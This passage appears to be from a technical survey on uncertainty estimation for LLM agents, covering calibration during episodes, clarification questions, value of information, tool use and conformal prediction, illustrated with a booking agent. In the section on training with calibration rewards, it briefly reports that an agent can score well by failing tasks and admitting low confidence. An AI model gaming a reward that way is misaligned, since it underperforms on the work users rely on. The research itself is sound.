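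Small samples limit most of these comparisons. In eight of the 20 combinations, fewer than 20 episodes had the rarer outcome. A typical 95% interval extended about 0.17 either side of the estimate in those eight, and about 0.10 in the other 12. On the airline tasks, the best agreement measure scored higher than the best self-judgement for all five models, but the difference was clearly above zero only for Qwen3.5-9B.

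### Agreement is not correctness

If the booking agent misreads "next Tuesday" as 3 March every time, ten runs will agree and all ten will be wrong. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) base a general objection on this problem in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*. The calculation of semantic entropy, for example, doesn't use the right answer.

They also show that common methods disagree about which answers are uncertain. On a set of science questions, they took the 10% of answers that each of three methods rated most uncertain. For each pair of methods, between 8% and 22% of the answers on at least one list were on both. Random lists would give about 5%.

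Chen and colleagues argue that an uncertainty estimate is of little use for safety if it describes what the model believes even when the belief is false. Defending an estimate as a description of belief certainly doesn't help if the purpose is to predict whether an episode will succeed. A stronger defence is that agreement predicts correctness in practice, as many AUROCs well above 0.5 show, but Chen and colleagues answer that a good AUROC can hide the most dangerous errors. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 episodes and fails in 10. If eight of the failures have the lowest confidence of all and two have the highest, the AUROC is 0.80, but any confidence threshold that lets the successes through also lets through the two confident failures.

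Chen and colleagues extend the objection to P(True), where it is less convincing. Their evidence is that a model's internal states form separate groups for answers with high and low P(True). We would expect such groups in any model that distinguishes the two kinds of answer, whether or not its judgements are accurate. Chen and colleagues exempt methods trained on known outcomes, which would include the Holistic Trajectory Calibration described earlier.

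The results from τ²-bench help to show when agreement is useful. Bouchard and Chauhan report that the judge found equivalent outcomes in 95% of pairs in which both runs succeeded, 22% of pairs with one success and one failure, and 40% of pairs in which both failed. Failures agree less often than successes, probably because most tasks have few correct outcomes and many wrong ones. If each run of a task succeeds with probability p, we can estimate how often a repeat will agree with it:

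- After a success: 0.95p + 0.22(1 − p).
- After a failure: 0.22p + 0.40(1 − p).

For a task with p = 0.7, the repeat agrees with a success 73% of the time and with a failure 27% of the time, so agreement is good evidence of success. For a task with p = 0.1, the rates are 29% and 38%, so agreement is evidence of failure. The two rates are equal at about p = 0.2. This calculation is rough because it applies the same three percentages to every task.

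Some measured results fit this pattern. GPT-4o mini succeeded on only 11% of telecom tasks, and trajectory equivalence had an AUROC of 0.34 there. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 20% of airline tasks, and action-set consistency had an AUROC of 0.22. The model failed all four attempts at 31 of the 50 airline tasks. But a low success rate doesn't always reverse the ranking. Qwen2.5-7B also succeeded on only 11% of telecom tasks, yet action-set consistency had an AUROC of 0.72. Agreement is therefore safest to use with agents that usually succeed, and even then it can't detect tasks where an agent fails the same way every time.

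Chen and colleagues propose testing estimates on tasks where a program can check correctness, and measuring what share of errors an estimate catches when it raises false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of correct answers. τ²-bench largely allows such automatic checking, but it is too small for this measurement. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only one false alarm is expected in 1,000 successful episodes, and the benchmark's three domains together have 278 tasks.

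### Calibration during an episode

A developer who wants to stop an agent partway through needs probabilities that are accurate before the end. To measure this, Lin and colleagues define the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, or TC-ECE. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose checkpoints in each episode by a rule that doesn't depend on the estimates, such as "every step".
2. Pair the estimate at each checkpoint, R̂(hₜ), with the episode's eventual outcome, Y.
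3. Put all the pairs together and calculate their expected calibration error.

The formula is the same as for ordinary ECE, with checkpoints in place of episodes, so an episode with 20 checkpoints counts 20 times even though it has only one outcome. Lin and colleagues therefore resample whole episodes to calculate confidence intervals.

They asked agents at every step for the probability that the whole task would succeed, and compared the answers with a baseline that knows only the step number. The baseline is a logistic regression fitted to other episodes. They used HotpotQA questions with a limit of six steps and ALFWorld household tasks with a limit of 50:

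| Model and task | Stated confidence: TC-ECE | Step number: TC-ECE | Stated confidence: AUROC | Step number: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

On HotpotQA, the differences could be due to chance once we allow for the number of comparisons. In ALFWorld, the step number was clearly better on both measures, because successful episodes tend to finish early while failing ones continue towards the step limit. Llama's stated confidence predicted failure worse than chance, since it tended to be higher at checkpoints in episodes that later failed.

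The baseline has an advantage in calibration because it learns from past outcomes, so Lin and colleagues also used past outcomes to recalibrate the stated confidence. For Llama, this reduced the TC-ECE to below 0.001, but the AUROC was still only 0.50. The recalibrated estimate had become almost constant, like the estimate from the base-rate forecaster that gives every booking a probability of 0.6.

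Pooling all checkpoints can also hide errors that change during an episode. For Qwen2.5-32B, the TC-ECE of 0.125 combines estimates that were 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Lin and colleagues found the same drift towards overconfidence in all four of their experiments, including a repeat of the HotpotQA test with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows average stated confidence minus the actual success rate, in percentage points:

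| Model and task | Early in the episode | Late in the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30 | +83 |

Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. In ALFWorld, "early" means the first ten steps and "late" means the last ten. Part of the drift occurs because easy tasks tend to finish sooner. Most of them are over by step 45, so an agent that repeated the same estimate throughout would become more overconfident as the episode went on. A well-calibrated agent would lower its estimate as the remaining steps ran out.

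Recalibrating all checkpoints together doesn't solve this problem. For Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, it reduced the TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. The drift shows up only in signed calibration gaps. Calculating a separate ECE for each step isn't enough to reveal it, because an ECE based on few checkpoints tends to be high by chance. The largest ECE at any one step was 2.3 times the pooled value, but simulated forecasts with perfect calibration typically gave a ratio of 2.2.

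A pooled AUROC has a similar weakness, since an estimate can score well by tracking task difficulty or how late a step comes, without indicating whether a particular attempt is going wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines separate measures to distinguish foresight from the effects of difficulty and step depth.

### Newer models and longer tasks

None of these comparisons includes the leading commercial models of late 2026, which mostly withhold token probabilities. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used open-weight models for this reason, but larger and newer ones: Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. The agents could make up to 80 tool calls to answer hard research questions from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and HLE. At every step, they stated their confidence from 0 to 100.

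The confidence stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, far above most of the τ²-bench results. This is likely because an agent can check its answer to such a question against the clues, while a customer-service agent may never learn that it has broken a rule. For two of the models, Li and colleagues also measured agreement among eight complete runs. The last confidence stated in a single run predicted failure better than every agreement measure on both sets of browsing questions, but some agreement measures did better on HLE.

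The same signal was weak earlier in the episode. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any token score had an average AUROC above 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 when the episode was 90% complete. Combining five signals with a trained classifier didn't help. Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents abandoning one line of search for another, which they detected from phrases such as "let me try a different approach". In BrowseComp, 87% of episodes contained such a change, with an average of 8.5 per episode. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 in the five steps before the last change and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. This fits their explanation, but steps after the last change are also closer to the answer, which alone could raise the correlation.

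Evidence on whether stronger models give better estimates is mixed. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before acting. On two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. But on HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro was worse calibrated than Qwen2.5-32B, with a TC-ECE of 0.248 compared with 0.125, even though it answered more questions correctly. Gemini's stated confidence still ranked episodes better than the step number did. In Li and colleagues' tests, the largest model, Kimi K2.6, had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.82 for its last stated confidence, while the smallest, Qwen3.5-27B, ranged from 0.80 to 0.92.

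### The shortage of step labels

All of these AUROCs and calibration errors measure how well the estimates predict the outcome of the whole episode. To test whether an estimate identifies the step at which something went wrong, researchers need labels for individual steps. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 benchmarks, of which four label every step, ten label intermediate milestones, and 30 grade only the whole episode. Labelling steps is slow because an episode can exceed a hundred steps, and a person may need hours just to learn a benchmark's rules.

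In their ALFWorld experiments, Lin and colleagues used the simulator's built-in planner to label the first step in each episode that took the agent further from its goal. This step came about a third of the way through the episode for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B. The average stated confidence in the action at that step was 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama. A monitor that raised an alarm only when confidence fell below 0.5 would have missed most of these first errors.

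*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* argues that long tasks allow many valid paths, so individual steps have no single correct label and only the final outcome is well defined. TC-ECE needs only that outcome. Lin and colleagues describe a technique from work on mathematical reasoning that estimates the probability of success at each step by restarting the agent from that step many times and counting how often it succeeds. For the booking agent, this would require a test system that can restore the state of every reservation and payment at any step.

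## When should an agent ask, check or stop?

An agent that is unsure can often get more information or hand the decision to someone else. If an employee asks for a flight "next Tuesday", the booking agent can ask which date she means, look in her calendar or pass the request to a travel manager. Each option takes time, and whether it lowers the risk of a wrong booking depends on why the agent is unsure.

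### Why adding up uncertainty is not enough

Suppose the agent considers 3 March and 10 March equally likely. If it guesses, its search has 1 bit of entropy. If it asks, the employee's reply has 1 bit and the search has none. By the chain rule, both episodes have the same total entropy, 1 bit, ignoring differences in wording. But the agent makes a wrong booking half the time if it guesses and almost never if it asks, because asking moves the entropy from the agent's action to the employee's reply.

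Oh and colleagues object that most rules for combining uncertainty across steps ignore what an agent learns as it acts. A running sum or maximum can never fall, so it can't show that a reply has resolved earlier uncertainty. An average can fall, but it may do so for the wrong reason. If an agent guesses and then makes a reservation and a payment, its low uncertainty about those later steps lowers the average, even though they don't confirm the guess.

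Average uncertainty fell more sharply late in the failed telecom episodes than in the successful ones. This may be because an agent can become more certain by committing itself to a mistake as well as by learning something. Oh and colleagues therefore call for models that take the type of action into account, because a question or a database lookup can reduce uncertainty, whereas a payment makes existing uncertainty more dangerous.

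To judge whether a question is worth asking, the agent has to predict the possible replies. The agent's own model poorly estimated the probability of the simulated user's exact wording, and real users may be even harder to predict because people write differently from language models. But the booking agent only needs the probability that the employee means the 10th, whatever words she uses, and a multiple-choice question removes most of the variation in wording.

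### Requests with something missing

The three lines of research that Kirchhof and colleagues propose are detecting underspecified requests, learning by asking, and expressing doubt in words.

A request can be underspecified because the task itself is unclear or because a necessary fact is missing. If t is a possible task, x the conversation so far and y the response, an unclear task adds uncertainty through the average

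P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | t) P(t | x) dt.

Kirchhof and colleagues illustrate a missing fact with the question "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?", whose answer depends on a country the user hasn't named. They cite a 2020 study that found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. A larger training set wouldn't solve the problem, because only the user knows which country she has in mind. In another study they cite, GPT-3.5 Turbo detected ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, but that model is several generations old.

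Newer systems detect unclear requests in a separate step. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* has the agent rate the request from 0 to 1 before it chooses an action. A rating of 0 means exactly one solution fits, and 0.5 means the agent would have to guess a preference the user probably has. *Ask or Assume* assigns detection and coding to different agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system resolved 69.4% of software tasks from which details had been removed, significantly more than a standard single agent.

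An agent that learns by asking is trying to solve one user's present problem, whereas in ordinary active learning a model chooses training examples for people to label so that it improves in general. The agent has to consider whether the user knows the answer. It can fail by asking too much, by giving a long reply that covers every case, or by making an assumption without telling the user. Kirchhof and colleagues concede that an agent could learn routine questions from enough recorded customer-service conversations, but it might still ask for a return date that the employee has already given, because agents usually ask for one at that point.

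The third proposal is for the agent to describe any remaining doubt in words. Instead of reporting "confidence 0.5", the booking agent could write, "'Next Tuesday' could mean 3 or 10 March, and your calendar shows no meeting in Lisbon on either day." The employee can then see the options, why the agent can't choose between them and what would settle the matter. The options given have to be the ones the model is actually considering, not a stock list from its training data. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that a number is better when another program has to act on it.

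### Choosing a question

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, give a procedure for deciding what to ask. Their agent, SAGE, measures doubt about the arguments of a tool call, such as the date and cabin class of a booking, instead of doubt about text. It works in five steps:

1. A language model proposes several candidate tool calls and marks any argument that it can't fill in.
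2. SAGE gives each candidate a certainty, the product of one factor per argument. The factor is 1 for a filled argument, 1/n for an empty one with n possible values, and 0.0001 if the possible values are unlimited. The published algorithm then rescales the certainties so that they add up to 1.
3. If the best candidate is above a threshold, SAGE carries it out. Otherwise the model writes several questions, each tied to particular arguments.
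4. SAGE scores the questions and asks the best one, unless its score is below a tenth of the best candidate's certainty or the agent has used up its allowance of questions. In those cases it carries out the best candidate.
5. The reply rules out some values, and SAGE recalculates the certainties.

The score estimates how much a reply would raise the certainty of the best candidate. A question q divides the candidates into groups C₁, …, C_M, one for each possible reply. If π(c) is the certainty of candidate c, then

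score(q) = Σₘ max π(c in Cₘ) − max π(c) − λ · (times SAGE has already asked about these arguments),

where λ is 0.5 in the experiments.

Suppose the booking agent proposes four complete calls, for 3 or 10 March and with or without a checked bag, each with a certainty of 0.25. "Which Tuesday?" splits the calls into two groups, and the best call in each has a certainty of 0.25, so the question scores 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25. A question about both the date and the bag scores 4 × 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.75, so SAGE would ask that one. Asking about the date again after the employee has answered would gain nothing and incur a penalty of 0.5.

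On ClarifyBench, a test that Suri and colleagues built, a simulated user makes requests about documents, vehicles, shares, travel and files. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, SAGE made more correct calls than the four alternatives and asked fewer questions:

| Method | Correct calls, ambiguous requests | Questions per task | Correct calls, complete requests | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
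| Basic agent with an "ask" tool | 42.9% | 2.68 | 61.2% | 2.15 |
| ProCOT (reasons about ambiguity first) | 54.3% | 2.07 | 67.0% | 2.14 |
| Active Task Disambiguation | 45.6% | 3.42 | 67.0% | 2.94 |
| Basic agent given the tools' argument lists | 55.7% | 2.56 | 68.1% | 2.10 |
| SAGE | 59.7% | 1.39 | 71.7% | 1.08 |

The fall in questions is a stronger result than the lead of four percentage points over the best alternative, which is small for 213 ambiguous requests whose scores varied widely. SAGE still asked roughly one question per task when the request was already complete. Raising the repetition penalty λ from 0 to 0.5 removed 18–27% of the questions and barely changed accuracy.

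SAGE considers uncertainty only among the calls that the language model proposes. If the model proposes a single complete call for 3 March, that call has a certainty of 1 and SAGE makes the booking. The certainties also ignore how likely each option is, so an empty cabin class with four options gets a factor of 1/4 even if the company always books economy. The underlying objective gives 1 for a correct call and 0 for any other, so it treats a wrong refundable ticket the same as a wrong non-refundable one. The first question about any argument also carries no penalty.

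### Does confidence rise as information arrives?

When an agent asks questions, its confidence should rise if the replies help and stay the same if they don't. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with guessing games in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*. In one game, a model tries to name a secret city from clues given one at a time, such as "Asia", "inland" and "tropical". At each turn the model guesses, and the researchers measure its confidence in the guess. They fixed the conversations in advance and kept only those in which the clues eventually identified a single answer. They also used two quiz datasets, whose questions have one answer from the start but become easier with each clue.

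One of the study's two measures, InfoECE, groups turns by the share of the conversation completed and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. The other, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs of turns in which the later turn has higher confidence, minus the share in which it has lower confidence, so 1 means confidence always rises.

Besides the usual estimators, Zhang and colleagues tried a new one called P(Sufficient). Unlike P(True), it uses the probability that the model assigns to the clues being enough to establish that no other answer fits. For the booking agent, this is the difference between "Is 3 March right?" and "Is 3 March the only date that fits what she wrote?" These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B in the city game:

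| Estimator | InfoECE (lower is better) | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| P(Sufficient) | 0.05 | 0.82 |

This was the best case for P(Sufficient). With the other three models, its InfoECE in the same game was between 0.27 and 0.35. On the quiz questions, agreement among samples was often better calibrated than P(Sufficient).

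Confidence can also rise just because a conversation has become longer. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues replaced a real clue with an empty exchange ("Is this a valid hint?" "Yes."). In the city game, the average P(True) of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.74 to 0.85 after the empty exchange, slightly more than after a real clue (0.83). P(Sufficient) mostly did better on this test. For Llama 3.1 70B, it fell from 0.14 to 0.03 after the empty exchange and rose to 0.28 after a real clue. But for Qwen2.5-72B, it fell from 0.65 to about 0.52 in both cases. P(Sufficient) also depended heavily on format. When Qwen2.5-7B received the clues of another game as a summary instead of a conversation, its P(Sufficient) dropped from 0.63 to 0.13, although its accuracy hardly changed.

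All four models date from 2024. P(Sufficient) needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with most leading commercial models. The games are also simpler than real conversations, in which users change their minds. Even a perfect estimator's confidence would sometimes fall after a useful reply. If the agent gives 10 March a 70% probability and the employee rules it out, two other dates may be left at 50% each. The reply has narrowed the options, but confidence in the best guess has fallen from 70% to 50%. It is therefore reasonable to expect confidence to rise steadily on average, but not to require it in every booking.

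InfoECE also has a practical limitation, because an agent can't calculate what share of a conversation is complete until it ends. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) calculates calibration error separately for each turn number, which an agent can track during the conversation.

### Searching is not checking

Agents also get information from tools, and some tools make them more confident in wrong answers. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared evidence tools, such as web search, with verification tools, such as a program that runs the agent's code. They tested Qwen2.5-3B without a tool, with a tool it had been prompted to use, and after reinforcement learning on using the tool. The table gives the average stated confidence on questions that the model got wrong in all three settings:

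| Tool and questions | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Code, AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference between search and code to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The agent may then treat having searched as support for its answer. This explanation is plausible but unproven. The search tests used factual questions and the code tests used mathematics, so the type of question could account for part of the difference, as could the training. Even where overconfidence was reduced, confidence in wrong answers was still almost 0.9.

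A tool result is evidence that an agent is right only to the extent that the result would probably have been different if the agent were wrong. Suppose the booking agent is 80% sure of the date. A fare search returns flights for either Tuesday, so its results should leave the agent's confidence at 80%. Suppose the agent then checks the date against her calendar, and this check passes for 95% of correct dates and 20% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a pass should raise its confidence to 0.76/(0.76 + 0.04) = 95%.

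Training can reduce the overconfidence that comes with search. One option is to reward the agent for a correct answer and subtract the squared error of its stated confidence q. With equal weights, however, a correct answer with q = 0 earns the same as a wrong answer with q = 0, so the agent can do fairly well by failing and admitting it. Under this reward, the calibration error of Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions was only 0.09, but its accuracy was 22%, compared with 43% after standard training. Xuan and colleagues' alternative gives every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0:

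- correct: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²);
- wrong: −β₂q²,

where β₁ and β₂ set the strength of the calibration terms. On a set of factual questions outside the training data, this reduced the calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.44 to 0.15 without lowering its accuracy. They tested only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in larger ones.

### The same risk can call for different decisions

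Even with a perfectly calibrated probability of failure, an agent needs to compare the cost of asking with the cost of a mistake to decide whether to ask. Suppose a booking has a 20% risk of being wrong, and asking the employee reduces the risk to 2% but takes $5 of their time. If a wrong booking costs $100, the expected loss is 5 + 0.02 × 100 = $7 with asking and $20 without. If the agent can undo the mistake for $10, the expected loss is $5.20 with asking and only $2 without. Because asking reduces the risk by 18 percentage points, it is worthwhile when a mistake costs more than 5/0.18, or about $28.

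Lin and colleagues state the general rule as a difference in expected utility, which they call the intervention advantage. For an intervention i after history hₜ,

Aᵢ(hₜ) = E[U | do(i), hₜ] − E[U | continue, hₜ],

where U is the utility of the outcome, including the cost of intervening. The agent should intervene if the difference is positive, and choose the intervention with the largest one. In the example, the advantage of asking is 13 when a mistake costs 100 and −3.2 when it costs 10. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person. A fixed threshold on risk is optimal for a single decision with fixed losses, but an agent makes many decisions with different losses.

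The cause of the risk matters as much as its size. Suppose that asking the employee costs 5, checking a live fare page costs 1 and handing the booking to a travel manager costs 12. Each booking below has a 20% risk. Asking reduces it to 2% if the date is unclear, checking reduces it to 3% if the fare may be out of date, and the manager reduces it to 1% in every case. Otherwise, the risk stays at 20%. The invented costs give these expected losses:

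| Source of doubt | Cost of a mistake | Continue | Ask | Check | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date unclear | 100 | 20 | **7** | 21 | 13 |
| Date unclear | 10 | **2** | 5.2 | 3 | 12.1 |
| Fare may be out of date | 100 | 20 | 25 | **4** | 13 |
| Company rule unclear | 100 | 20 | 25 | 21 | **13** |

The clarification prompt in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) tells the model not to ask users for data that a tool can retrieve.

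*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) turns the full rule into a procedure. A language model assigns probabilities to the user's possible goals, predicts the reply to each candidate question under each goal, and revises the probabilities for each reply. For each question, the agent then calculates how much better its best action would be, on average, after hearing the reply. It asks the question with the largest gain if that gain exceeds the penalty for asking, and otherwise acts.

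The researchers tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, and varied the penalty for asking a question. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives, including a confidence threshold, by hand. With this method, a developer doesn't have to find a new threshold whenever the stakes change, but does have to assign a value to each outcome and to the user's time, which is easier in a game than in a real business.

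Dong and colleagues look only one question ahead, which can make an agent stop asking too early. Take the four equally likely bookings from before, and suppose that a correct one scores 10 points and each question deducts 3. Booking at once scores 2.5 points on average. Learning the date raises this to 5, but the gain of 2.5 is less than the 3 points deducted, so the agent doesn't ask. Learning both the date and the baggage preference would raise the average to 10, a gain of 7.5, which is more than the 6 points deducted for two questions.

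The rule also depends on calibrated probabilities, which *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) emphasises for agents that must use resources to get information. If the agent estimates the 20% risk at 5% and expects a question to reduce it to 0.5%, it calculates an expected loss of 5.5 for asking and 5 for continuing, so it continues without asking. The drift towards overconfidence late in an episode is therefore especially harmful for the booking agent, because payment comes near the end.

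These calculations count only the present booking. When a mistake costs 10, asking which Tuesday the employee means isn't worthwhile for one trip, because it costs 5 and saves only 1.8. But if the agent stores her answer as a lesson about how she uses "next Tuesday", and the lesson is correct, the total saving exceeds the cost of asking by the third such request.

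## How should uncertainty be combined over many episodes?

A company that has used the booking agent for months may want to know whether the next booking will succeed, how many of the next ten will fail, and whether the agent is getting better or worse. With a calibrated probability, the company can answer only the first question. The second also depends on whether failures tend to occur together, and the third depends on how the success rate has changed.

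Changes in the success rate are hard to detect. If the rate falls from 80% to 70% between two periods, the company needs about 290 checked bookings from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes the bookings are independent, and dependence between them usually raises the number needed.

### Ten bookings with the same unknown success rate

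Suppose the company has checked eight bookings and found seven successes and one failure. If it considered all success rates equally likely beforehand, its belief about the rate is now a Beta(8,2) distribution, with mean 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8. Each further success adds 1 to the first number and each failure adds 1 to the second.

The next booking therefore succeeds with probability 8/10. If it does, the belief becomes Beta(9,2) and the booking after that succeeds with probability 9/11. The probability of ten successes in a row is

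8/10 × 9/11 × … × 17/19 = 72/342 ≈ 0.21.

If the company knew that the rate was exactly 0.8, the probability would be 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107. Uncertainty about the rate makes very good and very bad results more likely, without changing the average:

| Next ten bookings | Rate known to be 0.8 | Rate uncertain, Beta(8,2) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.26 | 1.71 |
| Chance of no failures | 11% | 21% |
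| Chance of five or more failures | 3% | 9% |

The bookings are dependent in this calculation even though the agent carries nothing from one to the next. They all have the same unknown success rate, so each outcome is evidence about the others. One failure lowers the estimate for the next booking from 0.80 to 8/11, or 0.73, although the failure itself has no effect on that booking.

The correlation between any two bookings is only 1/11, but its effect grows with the number of bookings. Over 100 bookings, the company should expect 20 failures whether or not it knows the rate, but the standard deviation is 4 if it knows the rate and 12.6 if it doesn't. Checking more outcomes reduces the uncertainty about the rate, which affects every booking. After 98 checked bookings with 79 successes, the belief would be Beta(80,20), and the standard deviation of failures over the next ten bookings would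 be 1.32, close to the 1.26 for a known rate.

### How memory adds a second kind of dependence

If the agent has a memory, the outcome of one booking can also change the next one's chance of success. Suppose that chance is the share of white balls in an urn that starts with eight white balls and two black ones. Each success adds a white ball because the agent stores something useful, and each failure adds a black ball because it stores something misleading.

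The chance of ten successes is again 8/10 × 9/11 × … × 17/19. Every possible sequence of successes and failures has the same probability as under the Beta(8,2) belief, which is a classic result about Pólya's urn. The company therefore can't tell from outcomes alone whether its agent has a fixed but unknown success rate or a memory that makes each success raise the chance of later successes and each failure raise the chance of later failures.

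Deleting the record of a failed booking has no effect if the rate is fixed, but in the urn it removes a black ball and makes the next booking safer. To find out which case applies, the company has to intervene, for instance by giving the same requests to a copy of the agent with its memory reset. The earlier example, in which 20 bookings used one lesson, was a case of shared ignorance because nothing that happened in those bookings changed the lesson. Real memories can transmit errors in less regular ways than the urn.

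### When the agent or its tools change

The Beta calculation and the urn both treat episodes as exchangeable, meaning every reordering of the same outcomes is equally likely. This assumption fails if the airline redesigns its search page, the developer switches to a new model, or the agent's memory gains lessons it didn't have in the spring. The old outcomes came from a different agent or environment. If the company keeps adding them to its Beta distribution, it becomes more certain of a rate that no longer applies.

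Pooling outcomes over time can hide a bad period, as pooling steps hid late overconfidence in the tests by Lin and colleagues. Suppose an agent always states 80% confidence and succeeds in 45 of 50 bookings before the search page changes, but only 35 of 50 after. Its overall expected calibration error is zero.

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, measure such bad periods with the worst-case local coverage error. If α is the intended error rate and errₜ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, it is the largest gap in any run of k consecutive predictions:

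LCEₖ = maxⱼ |α − (1/k)(errⱼ + … + errⱼ₊ₖ₋₁)|.

The worst of many periods will look bad partly by chance, so its figure should be compared with what chance alone would produce. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) plots its method's moving average next to that of a random sequence with exactly the intended error rate.

### Discounting and grouping old outcomes

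The simplest way to follow a changing agent is to give old outcomes less weight. If each booking counts 0.95 times as much as the one after it, the estimated success rate is about as precise as one based on 39 equally weighted bookings, however long the record is. Its standard error at a rate of 0.8 is about 6 percentage points. If the true rate suddenly falls, the estimate takes about 14 bookings to move halfway to the new rate. A factor of 0.99 reduces the standard error to about 3 points but lengthens the delay to 69 bookings. This method works well only if the agent changes slowly compared with that delay, and it comes with no guarantee.

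Success rates also vary between types of task, and a hierarchical model accounts for this. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested models on the 507 business tasks in ThinkingBox-Bench, with 20 attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of attempts at retail tasks and 50% at travel and hospitality tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of attempts at retail tasks and 8% at car insurance tasks.

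Such a model estimates a separate rate for each type and assumes that the rates come from a common distribution. Suppose the rates for flights, hotels and other common bookings are distributed roughly as Beta(8,2), and the agent has made only five rail bookings, two of which succeeded. The estimate for rail is (8 + 2)/(10 + 5) = 0.67, between the observed 0.40 and the overall 0.80. As the agent makes more rail bookings, the estimate moves towards their own success rate. But the common distribution has to fit the actual rates. Under Beta(8,2), a rate like Opus 4.6's 8% in car insurance is practically impossible, so a model with that assumption would correct its estimate far too slowly.

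Grouping episodes by task type also separates changes in the agent from changes in the tasks it is given. If 80% of a company's tasks resemble the retail tasks and 20% resemble the travel tasks, Opus 5 would succeed 75% of the time. If the shares were reversed, it would succeed 56% of the time, even though it is no worse at either type.

### Calibrating on whole sequences

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It requires a record of past cases with known answers, and it works even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated.

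*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot needs human help. In its method, KnowNo, a language model proposes several next actions and assigns a probability to each. KnowNo keeps only the actions with probabilities above a threshold. If one action is left, the robot carries it out, and if several are left, it asks a person to choose.

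Steps within a task depend on one another, which violates the usual assumptions. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole task as one case and score it by the lowest probability that the model assigned to a correct action at any step. If this score is above the threshold, the correct action at each step is in that step's set.

Suppose the booking company has 19 past bookings with known correct actions and calculates this score for each. For a 90% guarantee, it uses the second-lowest of the 19 scores as the threshold. When ranked with the old bookings, a new booking of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. Its score falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the two lowest places, with probability 2/20. The dependence between steps doesn't matter, because the company compares only whole bookings.

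With 400 calibration examples, Ren and colleagues could choose the threshold so that the guarantee held with 99% probability over the choice of those examples. Labelling that many multi-step tasks took about four hours. In a test with a robot arm sorting toy food, they aimed for a success rate of 75%. The robot completed 74% of 50 tasks, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of tasks, so the guarantee applies to the robot and the person together. A weaker model can meet the same target by asking for help more often.

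The guarantee also requires that the person always chooses correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen actions, and that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. An agent that updates its memory can break the last condition, because the input from which the model assigns probabilities changes over time.

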